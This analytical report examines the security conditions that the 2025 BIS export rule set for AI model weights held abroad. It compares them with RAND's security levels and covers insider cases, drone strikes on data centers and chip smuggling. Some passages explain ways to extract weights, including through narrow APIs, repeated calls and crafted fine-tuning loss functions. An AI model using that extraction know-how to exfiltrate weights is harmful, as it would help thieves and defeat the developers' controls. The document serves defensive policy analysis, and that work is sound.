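Force can also come from a third country. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged an Amazon facility in Bahrain. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first disruption of its kind and reports that the strikes came amid an Iranian barrage in response to US and Israeli attacks. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

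The strikes were attacks on buildings, and these reports mention no stolen data. They show that a data center abroad can come under military attack even when the host government wants to protect it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the cloud runs in physical buildings that a drone can hit. The diffusion rule would have allowed controlled weights in both the UAE and Bahrain, and its building rules did not address attacks from the air.

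Damage can make a later theft easier. A strike may open a wall or knock out the alarms, and repairs bring unfamiliar crews onto the site. An invading army could occupy the building with the servers still running. A careful company might have planned for this in its threat review.

### Is it easier to erase the weights than to protect the chips?

Erasing weights is much easier than saving chips. Overwriting a 2-terabyte file at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, but if the file is encrypted, the company only has to destroy every copy of the key, which can take less than a second. A developer with another copy elsewhere can erase the weights at the first sign of trouble, because it can reload them after a false alarm.

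The order to erase should not depend on people at the site, whom the host government can arrest, or on a cable that it can cut. The servers could instead request permission from the developer's home country every ten minutes and erase their keys and working memory if they receive no reply. But an ordinary cable fault would then interrupt the service unless the company had a second connection.

Erasing the weights works only if it happens before anyone steals them. A running server holds usable weights in its memory, so soldiers who arrive with the right experts might read them within the ten minutes, or interfere with the erasure mechanism. An intelligence service that copied the weights months earlier would still have them. Erasure also leaves the chips intact, so whoever seizes them can use them to run other models.

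Even so, a rule on emergency erasure would have been cheap and would have directly addressed the seizure of a building. The NSA guide in paragraph 15 advises companies to plan for secure deletion, but as a routine step when a process ends. BIS's seizure clause covered chips, and BIS required no plan for erasing the weights in a raid.

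## Could the personnel rules keep out a planted or recruited insider?

The personnel rules would have kept out people with a known record of working for a hostile state. They would have done much less against a spy with a clean record or employees whom a state recruited after they were hired. An OC4 operation includes specialists in human intelligence, so a state could try to recruit people who already worked in the building.

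BIS put the rules for staff in paragraph 18 and the rules on foreign ownership and influence, which bound only VEUs, in paragraph 13.

### Whom companies had to screen

In paragraph 18, BIS required companies to plan a vetting system for everyone with access to the data center or its "corresponding systems", screen anyone who could enter the data center without an escort, and run an insider-threat program based on a guide from CISA. BIS set specific tests only for the screening.

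| What the company finds | What BIS wanted it to do |
|---|---|
| The person is on a US Treasury sanctions list | BIS stated no consequence, though exclusion is the obvious one |
| Past work for the government, military or intelligence service of a restricted destination | Exclude the person |
| Past work for anyone on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply | Exclude the person |
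| Past work for another company headquartered in a restricted destination | Look into continuing ties, obligations and other possible motives |

BIS wrote that companies "must" screen these people but "should" exclude those with a disqualifying job, so a company might have argued that exclusion was only recommended.

The employment tests had no time limit. A Russian engineer who spent a year in a government ministry and then emigrated would have failed them twenty years later. So would a former technician at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, because Huawei is on the Entity List. But the test for past government work covered only restricted destinations, so a former officer of the host country's intelligence service could have passed unless that service was on a US sanctions list or the Entity List. The building rules gave little protection against a host government either.

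### What the screening would have missed

No competent intelligence service would send someone whose name is on a public sanctions list. The employment tests are more useful because they rule out an applicant who openly lists five years at a Chinese ministry. A state would have had to find someone without such a record or invent a false work history, which takes time and creates chances for mistakes. But intelligence services routinely invent such histories and can set up a company that confirms a fake job to anyone who calls. A private employer can't check another country's files for secret government work.

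The screening would have been even weaker against insiders recruited after they passed it. A technician could pass honestly, then run up gambling debts or learn that the police have visited his parents. BIS set no date for repeating the checks. Its extra vetting could have covered debts and relatives, but only for people who had worked for companies from restricted destinations. If an engineer had parents in Shanghai but had worked only for American companies, the company had no reason under the specific tests to ask about them.

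The number of people with access also matters. Suppose 200 people can reach the weights and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of becoming a spy. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one spy within a year is 63 percent. Better screening that halves each person's risk would reduce this to 39 percent, and so would halving the number of people with access. Cutting access to 20 people would reduce it to about 10 percent. BIS addressed this through the NSA guide's advice to restrict access to a set of privileged users, but didn't say how small the set should be.

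### How a US security clearance compares

A US security clearance involves a much closer look at a person's life, and a government agency makes the decision.

| | Paragraph 18 | US security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The company or a firm it hires | Usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Which records | Sanctions lists and employment history, plus whatever the company adds | A long questionnaire, criminal and credit records, government files and, for higher clearances, interviews with people who know the applicant |
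| Citizenship | No rule | US citizens, with rare exceptions |
| Renewal | No set interval | Traditionally every five years for Top Secret and ten for Secret; continuous automated checks have largely replaced this |
| Changes in a person's life | Left to the insider-threat program | The holder must report certain foreign travel, foreign contacts and financial problems |

Even this process misses spies. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent with access to highly classified material, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for about two decades before his arrest in 2001. But clearances make it more likely that someone will notice a new debt or an unexplained trip.

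A private company abroad couldn't reproduce this process. It could check public sanctions lists, ask for a full work history and call former employers, but it would have no right to search intelligence files and often no right to see police or credit records. Poland, for example, was outside the listed countries but is in the European Union, where data-protection law lets a private employer process criminal records only if EU or national law authorizes it. An applicant's consent may not be enough, because someone who needs the job isn't entirely free to refuse.

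BIS based its tests on past employers rather than nationality, which probably made the tests easier to defend under discrimination law. They would still have excluded many more Chinese and Russian immigrants than other applicants, so a court might have asked the company to justify them. BIS didn't say what a company should do if local law prohibited a check. Some governments vet workers at sensitive sites themselves and have much better records than a company does, but a company that relies on this vetting lets the host government decide who passes.

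A company that collected more information would also have had more to protect. According to ProPublica, a breach that investigators attributed to Chinese state hackers exposed the personal information of more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US clearances. Files about debts and foreign relatives can help a company vet staff, but a foreign intelligence service can use them to choose whom to approach.

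### Foreign control of the company

Paragraph 13 addressed the risk of a hostile state influencing the company itself. An owner or senior manager working for such a state could hire a spy, weaken the vetting or give the spy access to the weights.

BIS required a VEU and its parent companies and subsidiaries to have no foreign ownership, control or influence "factors" related to a restricted destination. It borrowed the method from the US rules for contractors that handle classified information. Reviewers also had to consider the company's finances, counterintelligence concerns about its managers and owners, its history of unauthorized technology transfers, and any security agreements between the governments involved. Paragraph 2 separately banned ties to certain foreign military and intelligence organizations, including ties employees had through their work.

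The US government sometimes lets a foreign-owned defense contractor keep its classified work if trusted US citizens control that part of the business. BIS was stricter in this respect, offering no such compromise for influence from a restricted destination. It also recognized that a company in financial trouble could be vulnerable to pressure, but it set no general test for the debts of employees with access to the model weights.

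### What the insider-threat program could add

The program was the only part of paragraph 18 designed to detect a change in a trusted employee. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* uses case studies and explains how to build a threat management team, a group that assesses worrying behavior and decides what to do. The American Public Power Association quotes the guide's advice that a program should help people and not become a "gotcha" program. That advice is sensible for a data center, because an employee in debt to a stranger who asks odd questions about the server room is more likely to tell a manager who might help than one who will fire him immediately.

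The guide has to suit organizations of very different sizes, including small companies with one person working on insider threats. BIS required a "comprehensive" program that followed the guide, but set no minimum staff and no list of warning signs to monitor. The version available in January 2025 dated from 2020. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA released a revision on 9 September 2026 with new guidance on hybrid and remote work. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) also lists new material on access control and visitor screening. BIS hadn't named an edition, so it's unclear whether companies would have had to follow the new one.

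### Administrators who never enter the building

An administrator working remotely from abroad can do more harm than a cleaner in the server hall, but BIS applied its employment tests only to people with unescorted access to the data center. Remote administrators had access to the data center's systems, so they came under the general vetting plan, for which the company could choose the tests. BIS would have had difficulty arguing that "access to the data center" included access over a network, because the rule's previous sentence mentions the facility and its systems separately.

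Control PS-7, the NIST rule on contractors' staff, narrowed this gap a little. The NSA guide also called for two people to take part whenever anyone accessed the weights, but Microsoft's work for the Defense Department shows how a check by a second person can fail.

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that engineers in China had helped maintain the department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department didn't allow foreigners to handle its sensitive data, so Microsoft used Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to supervise the engineers. An engineer in China took on a repair, met an escort by video call, and sent commands, which the escort copied into the government's system.

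The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts wouldn't know if a program with a harmless name did something malicious. One of Microsoft's contractors, whose team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month, advertised the job at pay starting from $18 an hour. The advertisement required a Secret clearance but described technical skills only as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". NIST's guidelines for supervised maintenance, by contrast, call for escorts who are "technically qualified".

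Microsoft said the engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that requests went through an internal review. Erickson thought there were limits to what an attacker could disrupt. ProPublica found no proof that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack. But Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told its reporters that China could place an intelligence officer in one of these jobs or press an existing engineer for information.

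Microsoft received FedRAMP authorization for highly sensitive data in 2016, around the time it began using escorts. It says it disclosed the arrangement to the government, but a security plan it submitted to the Defense Department did not mention foreign engineers, according to a copy ProPublica obtained. An assessor or official who relied on such a plan could have missed the weakest part of the system.

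Soon after the story became public, Microsoft said it would stop using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud services, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported. The rules that followed in September were narrower. According to ProPublica, they banned staff based in China but only required companies to keep a record of maintenance by other foreign engineers. Microsoft also confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, another service for government customers, but did not tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts.

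The employment tests in paragraph 18 might not have caught these engineers even if BIS had applied them to remote staff. Microsoft is headquartered in the United States, so working for it in Beijing doesn't count as working for a company headquartered in China. Letting someone in China open the weights file would probably have broken export law anyway, but an engineer can send a command that copies the file elsewhere without seeing what's in it.

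### Would paragraph 18 have flagged Linwei Ding?

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole documents about the company's AI data centers, with design details of its chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Neither the indictment's summary of the trade secrets nor the government's account of the verdict mentions model weights, but the case shows how long an insider can go unnoticed at a company with extensive security.

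According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He uploaded more than 1,000 files over almost a year, starting on 21 May 2022. Less than a month after the uploads began, a Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He didn't tell Google about the job offer or Zhisuan.

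Google logged file transfers, required two-factor login and compared badge scans with login locations. It noticed a new set of uploads in December 2023, while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google discovered the earlier thefts only on 29 December, about 19 months after the first upload, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive. Investigators found the uploads in Google's records of his network activity, as well as video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

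In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Both sides have appealed. The case is therefore good evidence about employees who steal for their own benefit, but it tells us little about spies planted by China.

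Paragraph 18 would almost certainly have let Google hire Ding. He moved from China to California at 23, after college, and worked for the US companies Marvell and Cadence before Google, according to The Wire China. None of those jobs would have made him fail the employment tests or triggered extra vetting. The sanctions check wouldn't have stopped him either, since the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan only in October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A clearance requirement would normally have excluded him because he is a Chinese citizen, but it would also have excluded a great many honest engineers.

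An insider-threat program had a better chance. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and joined investor meetings there for the company that had offered him the job. A team that compared his travel with his uploads might have caught him much earlier, but Google already collected much of this information and didn't connect it in time.

Stealing weights would have been harder for Ding, because moving such a large file is easier to notice than moving a few PDFs. But an employee working for a state could install a small program or plug in a device, then leave the state's hackers to get the file out.

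## Which weight-security level would a compliant facility have reached?

BIS built paragraph 14 on FedRAMP High, but meeting that standard would not by itself have brought a facility to SL4, the level that should stop ordinary state operations. FedRAMP High's controls are only one of the 41 measures that RAND adds at SL4, and a company also needs everything on the lists for SL1, SL2 and SL3.

A facility that met only the conditions for storing weights would probably have reached SL2, with parts of SL3 and a few measures from SL4. This rating is original to this report, because nobody appears to have published an assessment of BIS's conditions on RAND's scale. SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target, but RAND recommends SL3 against criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 against an ordinary state operation.

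### The conditions against RAND's lists

The table covers paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. It assumes a company that did only what the text plainly required. A row gets a level if BIS required RAND's main measures for that level, or something close to them. Where RAND adds no measures at a level, the facility passes that level automatically.

| Area | What BIS required | Highest level met | First measure missing for the next level |
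|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Dedicated devices; encrypted and isolated storage | SL2 | A small number of central locations, with no way for staff to make extra copies |
| Permitted interfaces | Output limits; a narrow API on fast connections | SL2 | Copy-resistant access for everyone, including the company's own engineers |
| Encryption and confidential computing | Encryption of stored and moving weights; keys in a hardware security module | SL3 | Confidential computing |
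| Network isolation | "Aggressively isolate" the weights; block unapproved traffic | SL2 | The "Advanced" stage of CISA's zero-trust model |
| Physical security | Guards at chosen entrances; patrols or an alarm; no windows | SL2 | Monthly searches for unauthorized devices |
| Personnel | Employment checks; an insider-threat program | SL2 | Extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights |
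| Supply chain | NIST's supplier controls; tamper detection | SL2 | Proof that suppliers with sensitive access are as secure as the company |
| Testing by attack teams | Penetration tests, red-team exercises and attempts to enter the building | SL2 | An elite, well-funded outside team with access to the code and staff logins |

In several rows, the BIS requirements fall just short of SL3. BIS and RAND both call for dedicated storage devices, but BIS only barred other organizations from using them. RAND also bars the company's own less secure programs, and it applies the rule to devices that hold encryption keys. The bigger gap is in controlling the number of copies. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve any new copy of the full weights. BIS had no such rule for copies within the facility, beyond NSA's advice that two people should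 take part whenever anyone accesses the weights.

RAND and BIS chose the same CISA guide for the insider-threat program, but RAND adds repeat screening and limits how many people have each kind of access. Its SL3 list allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights under a strict output limit, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the total falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. BIS set no such limits, so a facility with 500 privileged users could have complied.

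The missing searches for devices matter because a monthly search might find a planted remote-control cable before the thief has copied much. RAND also wants people to check the premises for intruders about once an hour, whereas BIS let a company install an alarm instead of running patrols. RAND wants the company itself or a high-end security firm to do the guarding rather than the building's owner, a requirement that would have affected many rented halls.

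The testing row has a similar gap. BIS required testers to try to get into the building, which is an SL3 measure. But RAND's SL3 team is much better equipped than the usual hired testers, because it knows how the system works, has read the code, and has an employee's login so that it can act as an insider. At SL4, the company also runs software next to the weights that continually tries to send data out. BIS didn't require this, though it would have directly tested the output limits in paragraph 15.

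The network row depends on zero trust, a network design that verifies every request, even one from inside the network. CISA describes four stages of adopting it, and RAND assigns one to each level from SL1 to SL4. BIS didn't name a stage. A facility that blocked unapproved traffic and required multi-factor login would probably have reached the second stage, which RAND assigns to SL2, but BIS gave it no reason to go further.

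Encryption has the only SL3 rating in the table, and that rating is a little generous because it assumes the company used 256-bit encryption. RAND calls for this at SL2 and adds no encryption measure at SL3. At SL4, RAND calls for confidential computing "when available". RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing for AI chips didn't yet protect against physical attacks, so a company would have struggled to meet this measure even if BIS had required it.

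Validated end users (VEUs) would have done somewhat better on the supply chain, because paragraphs 3 and 16 restricted some Chinese equipment and protected shipments. They would still have missed SL3, since BIS didn't make them prove that a supplier with access to sensitive material had security as good as their own.

Although BIS's conditions left gaps at SL3, they included some measures that RAND leaves until SL4. NSA's guide advises switching off communication features that storage devices don't need, and FedRAMP High allows only approved programs to run. VEUs also had to undergo a review for foreign influence, and RAND recommends similar guidelines for vetting investors.

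### Paragraph 15(c) and RAND's "Permitted Interfaces"

The closest match is between paragraph 15(c) and RAND's SL3 measures on access to the weights, which RAND calls "Permitted Interfaces". Both limit how fast data can leave and let people use the weights through a limited set of functions, and both give inference and fine-tuning as examples. BIS wanted the API "thoroughly reviewed and secured to prevent model extraction attacks", while RAND wants the security team to certify that the interface's functions are difficult to abuse for extracting the full weights.

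BIS could have used RAND's report, which was available by June 2024, seven months before BIS published the rule. But BIS's conditions don't mention RAND. The similarity alone doesn't prove a connection, because both could have taken the same ideas from security specialists.

RAND's version is much stricter about the company's own staff. At SL3, even authorized engineers can't read the weights directly over an ordinary connection. They have three options:

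- use functions that the security team has certified
- run any code they like on a server that lets very little data out
- work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out electronic storage.

RAND admits that popular software for debugging and for studying how models work fits none of these, because it gives the user full access to the weights. BIS required a narrow API only where the weights could be copied out in six months or less. If the connection was too slow for that, an engineer could have had full read access, as long as a second person took part.

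RAND would also allow far less data to leave. For the server that runs any code, it suggests a limit of less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, for all users together. A connection just slow enough to fall outside BIS's test could carry almost two full copies of the weights a year, about 200 times as much.

RAND had already advised companies to assume that a thief will store each weight in only 4 bits and may need only part of the model. For models made of many specialized parts, it warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommended treating the file as at least ten times smaller than it is in memory. For a 2-terabyte model, that means planning for the theft of 200 gigabytes or less. BIS did not include this adjustment in its six-month test.

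RAND's advice on fine-tuning shows how hard it is to judge whether an API is narrow. An engineer can copy a whole model through a function that returns one weight at a time by calling it a trillion times. If engineers can choose their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's answers during training, they can also write one whose scores reveal the weights. BIS accepted fine-tuning as an example of a narrow API, but whether a company's version was safe would have depended on how well its reviewers understood tricks like these.

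### Why the lowest row counts most

An attacker needs only one way in, so strong security in one area does little to make up for weak security in another. Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of succeeding through the network, 5 percent through the building, 5 percent through a supplier and 40 percent through a bribed employee. The average is about 14 percent, but the state would choose the bribe. If the company spends heavily to cut each of the first three chances to 1 percent, the average falls to about 11 percent, but the state's best chance is still 40 percent.

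RAND likewise says of its lists that more investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for gaps in another. In its example, a company has excellent security, but a thief can still steal the weights by taking an extra, poorly guarded copy.

The rows in the table aren't all separate ways in. Encryption is a second barrier against a burglar who has got past the guards, so a weak row is less serious if another strong barrier stands behind it. Testing isn't a way in, but poor testing makes every other row less trustworthy.

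RAND allows for this by counting independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It calls for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. BIS required a "defense-in-depth framework" but gave no number. A company could have counted a guard, an alarm and a password as defense in depth, even though one corrupt administrator might get past all three. We can't assume that a compliant facility would have had a strong barrier behind each weak one, so the lowest rows, which are at SL2, should set the overall level.

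### Which readings would change the result?

A strict regulator could have got more out of the same text. Five clauses matter most:

- **Isolation.** If "aggressively isolate" meant keeping the weights in a few central vaults, storage would reach SL3.
- **The six-month test.** If companies had to assume a compressed file and add up all their connections, interfaces would come much closer to SL3.
- **Tampering.** Paragraph 14(d) required mechanisms to "detect and defeat tampering". If that included regular searches for planted devices, physical security would be close to SL3.
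- **Insider threats.** BIS wanted a "comprehensive" program. If that included repeat screening, personnel would be close to SL3 too.
- **The threat review.** If a company named a state as its likely attacker and planned accordingly, it might have hired a much better red team and examined its suppliers more closely.

If all five were read strictly, a facility could have reached roughly SL3. The threat review could have made the most difference because it affects every row, but it was also the easiest to satisfy on paper.

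I can't find a reasonable reading of the rule under which compliance would have required SL4. BIS's text has nothing equivalent to confidential computing, a total output limit built into the hardware, or four independent security layers. It also doesn't require audits of the code inside the hardware, which RAND wants for every device and describes as a particularly large gap for AI chips and network cards. A company could have chosen to add these measures after an honest threat review and reached SL4, but a less careful competitor could have complied without them.

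At SL2, RAND wants developers to put a secret piece of text before each user's prompt, which makes the model's output harder for an attacker to control, and to train the model on examples of known attacks. BIS required neither, which is an argument for a rating below SL2. I don't lower the rating for this, because RAND considers such AI-specific measures less reliable than most of the others, and they concern the model rather than the facility.

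RAND's security levels apply to a whole organization, including its laptops, office security and remote-work rules. BIS's conditions applied mostly to the data center, so a compliant facility could have belonged to an organization that fell below SL2.

A compliant facility would have reached somewhere between SL2 and SL3, and probably SL2, because a company that wanted to save money would have chosen the cheaper reading of a vague clause.

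### Would a completed list prove the level?

RAND's lists are informed estimates. RAND consulted experts repeatedly, looked for compromises where they disagreed, and expects the lists to need corrections. It says that judging which real systems meet each level is difficult and even controversial, because systems differ, experts disagree and the field keeps changing.

RAND's experts agreed more easily on which measures to list than on which ones contributed most to security, so partial compliance is hard to interpret. A facility with 80 percent of the SL3 measures might have nearly all of the protection, or it might lack the one measure that would have stopped a theft.

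Some of RAND's example figures also conflict. For the SL3 server that runs any code, it suggests a limit of less than 1 percent of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. But it also suggests allowing each researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full allowance, 600 gigabytes would leave the server in a year. The allowance works well against one dishonest researcher, who would need more than 80 years to take the whole file, but much less well against a hacker who controls every account.

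The SL4 limit, by contrast, is too strict for commercial use. RAND suggests that no more than 5 percent of the weights' size should leave the protected area in a year, counting all connections. For a 1-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes per second, enough to send uncompressed text to about eight users at once. A data center serving thousands of users therefore couldn't have met the SL4 output limit as RAND illustrated it. RAND says more research is needed to set this threshold, so the weights would not necessarily be easy to steal from a facility that exceeded 5 percent.

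The quality of the work also matters, since an insider-threat program can consist of experienced investigators or only a yearly slide presentation. RAND tries to account for some of this by describing the security team's size and experience. For SL3, it recommends at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, including at least one person with practical experience with state-level attackers. For SL4, it recommends about 100 people, including at least ten with that experience. BIS required a security operations center but didn't set its size or the experience of its staff.

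A missing measure doesn't prove that a facility is insecure. RAND accepts that a company may reach the same goal in a slightly different way, and says its lists are more useful for spotting an organization that consistently falls short. BIS's conditions consistently fell short of SL3, missing it in seven of the eight areas.

### What levels do AI companies reach now?

Published estimates suggest that leading AI companies moved from between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024 to roughly SL3 by spring 2026. These estimates are all informed guesses, since outsiders can't inspect most of what the companies do.

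The earliest estimate comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by the director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI. He thought most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3 and weren't secure even against moderately funded state attacks. He had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, when its security team was two people working part time. The team had grown to a few dozen by the time of the talk.

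Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given in May, that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, while some were still much lower. Thiergart co-leads a group that is trying to make SL5 possible, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* places leading companies at broadly SL3 as of about May 2026. According to the essay, Anthropic has one SL4 measure in place, allowing only approved programs to run, and has made progress toward another by limiting outgoing data, though it does this in the network rather than in hardware. The essay also reports some evidence that OpenAI is taking similar steps, though OpenAI has published less about them.

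The same essay describes incidents that make SL3 look like an optimistic estimate. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor. Using the model is different from stealing its weights, but RAND's SL3 list requires suppliers with sensitive access to be as secure as the company itself, and this contractor apparently wasn't. A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of its programming agent.

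Developers rarely claim a level. Anthropic meant its May 2025 protections to stop attackers close to those in RAND's description of SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to SL2, SL3 and SL4, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, found that it doesn't specify the measures for reaching them. Google DeepMind expects those measures to "evolve substantially", which is reasonable in a young field, but it means outsiders have no specific measures to check.

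Experts also disagree about whether SL3 is enough. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says SL3 was appropriate for the models of its time, mainly because criminals might steal weights and publish them. It says real assurance would require SL5, but that a careful company shouldn't adopt SL5 on its own, partly because less careful rivals would rush ahead.

If the 2026 estimate is right, BIS's minimum was about one level below leading developers' existing practice at home. A developer that brought its own practices to a foreign data center would have exceeded the conditions in most areas. However, BIS also allowed other companies from the listed countries to run the facility, and these estimates don't cover them. A small cloud company that had never guarded model weights could have met the conditions at SL2 and received the same weights.

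## What would the requirements have deterred, and was that their purpose?

The requirements would mainly have deterred approved companies from passing chips or model weights to forbidden users. They would probably also have pushed careless operators to adopt basic security measures. They would have done little to deter a foreign intelligence service, because the penalties would have fallen on the company it broke into. BIS and the White House wanted to keep hostile states from getting the weights, but their announcements didn't claim that the requirements would stop the most capable states.

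### What BIS and the White House said

In its press release of 13 January 2025, BIS said the security conditions were meant to safeguard the storage of the most advanced models and reduce the risk of chip diversion. In a fact sheet on the same rule, the White House listed the security standards for model weights among the actions against "countries of concern", and said they would let companies store and use the models around the world "while helping prevent illicit adversary access".

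Hostile states were therefore among the intended targets. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would help keep the technology from foreign adversaries, but security that stopped only one theft in three would be enough to do that. Neither document says how capable an attacker the conditions should stop, or that a compliant data center could withstand a determined intelligence service.

BIS wrote at the start of the rule's preamble that advanced models could help malicious actors develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, but could bring large benefits in the hands of "validated entities operating under secure conditions". According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and BIS thought this kind of evasion was an even greater risk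 for model weights, because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere instantly. Gibson Dunn describes the security measures for weights abroad as a way to reduce the risk of diversion.

A subsidiary that sends its chips to China already holds them lawfully, so BIS can threaten to take away its access, but it can't threaten a hacker that way. Although many of the conditions in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 hinder both, BIS designed its reporting and penalties for the subsidiary.

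### How BIS would have tracked the chips

A validated end user (VEU) had to account for its chips several times a year. The table combines the duties in Supplement No. 10 with those elsewhere in the rule, based on AGORA's copy of the text.

| Duty | What the company had to do | What BIS could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Report each February and August on the chips it had bought, moved and installed, including losses, failures and resales | Whether chips had gone missing |
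| Inventory report | Report each January and July which controlled items it had received and when; national VEUs also listed their customers | Whether deliveries matched the count, and who was using the chips |
| Notice of moves | For universal VEUs, give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries and 180 days' notice before shipments to a new data center | Where the chips should be |
| Notice of failures | Tell BIS whenever it wasn't meeting a requirement | Problems that arose between audits |
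| Records and audits | Keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of its records and facilities | Whether the reports were true |

Suppose a company in Malaysia reported receiving 20,000 chips in July but had only 19,000 installed in August. BIS could ask where the other 1,000 were and inspect the site. The company might say those chips had failed, but paragraph 17 required it to dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify. Failed chips no longer counted toward a national VEU's limit, so without this requirement a company could have sold 1,000 working chips, reported them as failures and bought replacements.

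The paragraph on chip counts appears to contain a drafting mistake. It requires a "complete" accounting, but one clause, read literally, excludes chips installed in countries outside the allied list. BIS would then have received a detailed count for Germany and none for Malaysia, where it was more worried about diversion. The separate inventory report would have supplied much of the missing information.

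National VEUs also had to explain in their applications how they could verify that their chips hadn't left the approved country. BIS gave the example of measuring ping times, which show how long a machine takes to answer a signal from a secure server nearby. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a machine that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, since the signal makes a round trip. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a machine moved there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a secure server in Kuala Lumpur. The owner could delay the answer, but that would only make the machine seem farther away.

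A forbidden user, such as a Chinese company, can also rent chips over the internet without the chips leaving the building. Counting the chips wouldn't reveal this. BIS didn't require universal VEUs to provide customer lists, which might have revealed it unless the renter used a front company.

### Two smuggling cases

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips. The chip counts would not have caught them, because they were traders rather than an approved data center. BIS would still have had to rely on customs checks, informants and the chip sellers to catch such smugglers.

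A second case is closer to what BIS had in mind. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a maker of AI servers, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, they set out thousands of dummy servers to convince inspectors that the real ones were still there. If the Southeast Asian company had been a VEU, hiding the diversion would have required it to file false reports twice a year and keep five years of matching records. It would also have had to let BIS into its facilities.

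Inspectors who only count the servers in the racks may miss dummy servers like the alleged ones. They would probably catch the fraud if they switched on a random sample of servers and checked their serial numbers. BIS had the right to audit facilities but didn't say how often it would or what its auditors would test.

### Why the penalties wouldn't reach an intruder

The main threat to an approved company was losing its status. BIS could revoke it for one country or worldwide, refuse further chips or export licenses, and seek other penalties under US law. At $30,000 a chip, a national VEU's full chip allowance for one country would have been worth about $9.6 billion.

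Suppose such a company could earn an extra $20 million by selling 1,000 chips to a smuggler. If BIS had a 10 percent chance of finding out, and revocation would cost the company $500 million in business, the expected loss would be $50 million. A company that wanted to keep growing would turn the smuggler down. A front company that planned to close after one large delivery might accept, so BIS also reviewed applicants' owners and histories before approving them.

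A foreign intelligence service would hold no VEU status and file no reports. US prosecutors could charge its hackers but could rarely arrest any who stayed in their own country. The conditions could still discourage the service by making the theft harder, and a criminal group might choose an easier target. That effect comes from the locks, alarms and network controls. BIS's power to punish the data center adds to it only by making the company maintain those protections.

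The reports were also poorly suited to detecting a theft of weights, because a company whose weights had been copied could still truthfully report that every chip was in place. BIS didn't ask companies to count copies of a model, and no clause plainly required them to tell BIS if one was stolen. Companies had to report any requirement they had failed to meet, but a state might get past the defenses of a facility that had met them all. NIST's controls do require companies to report security incidents, but paragraph 14 didn't say that BIS should receive those reports.

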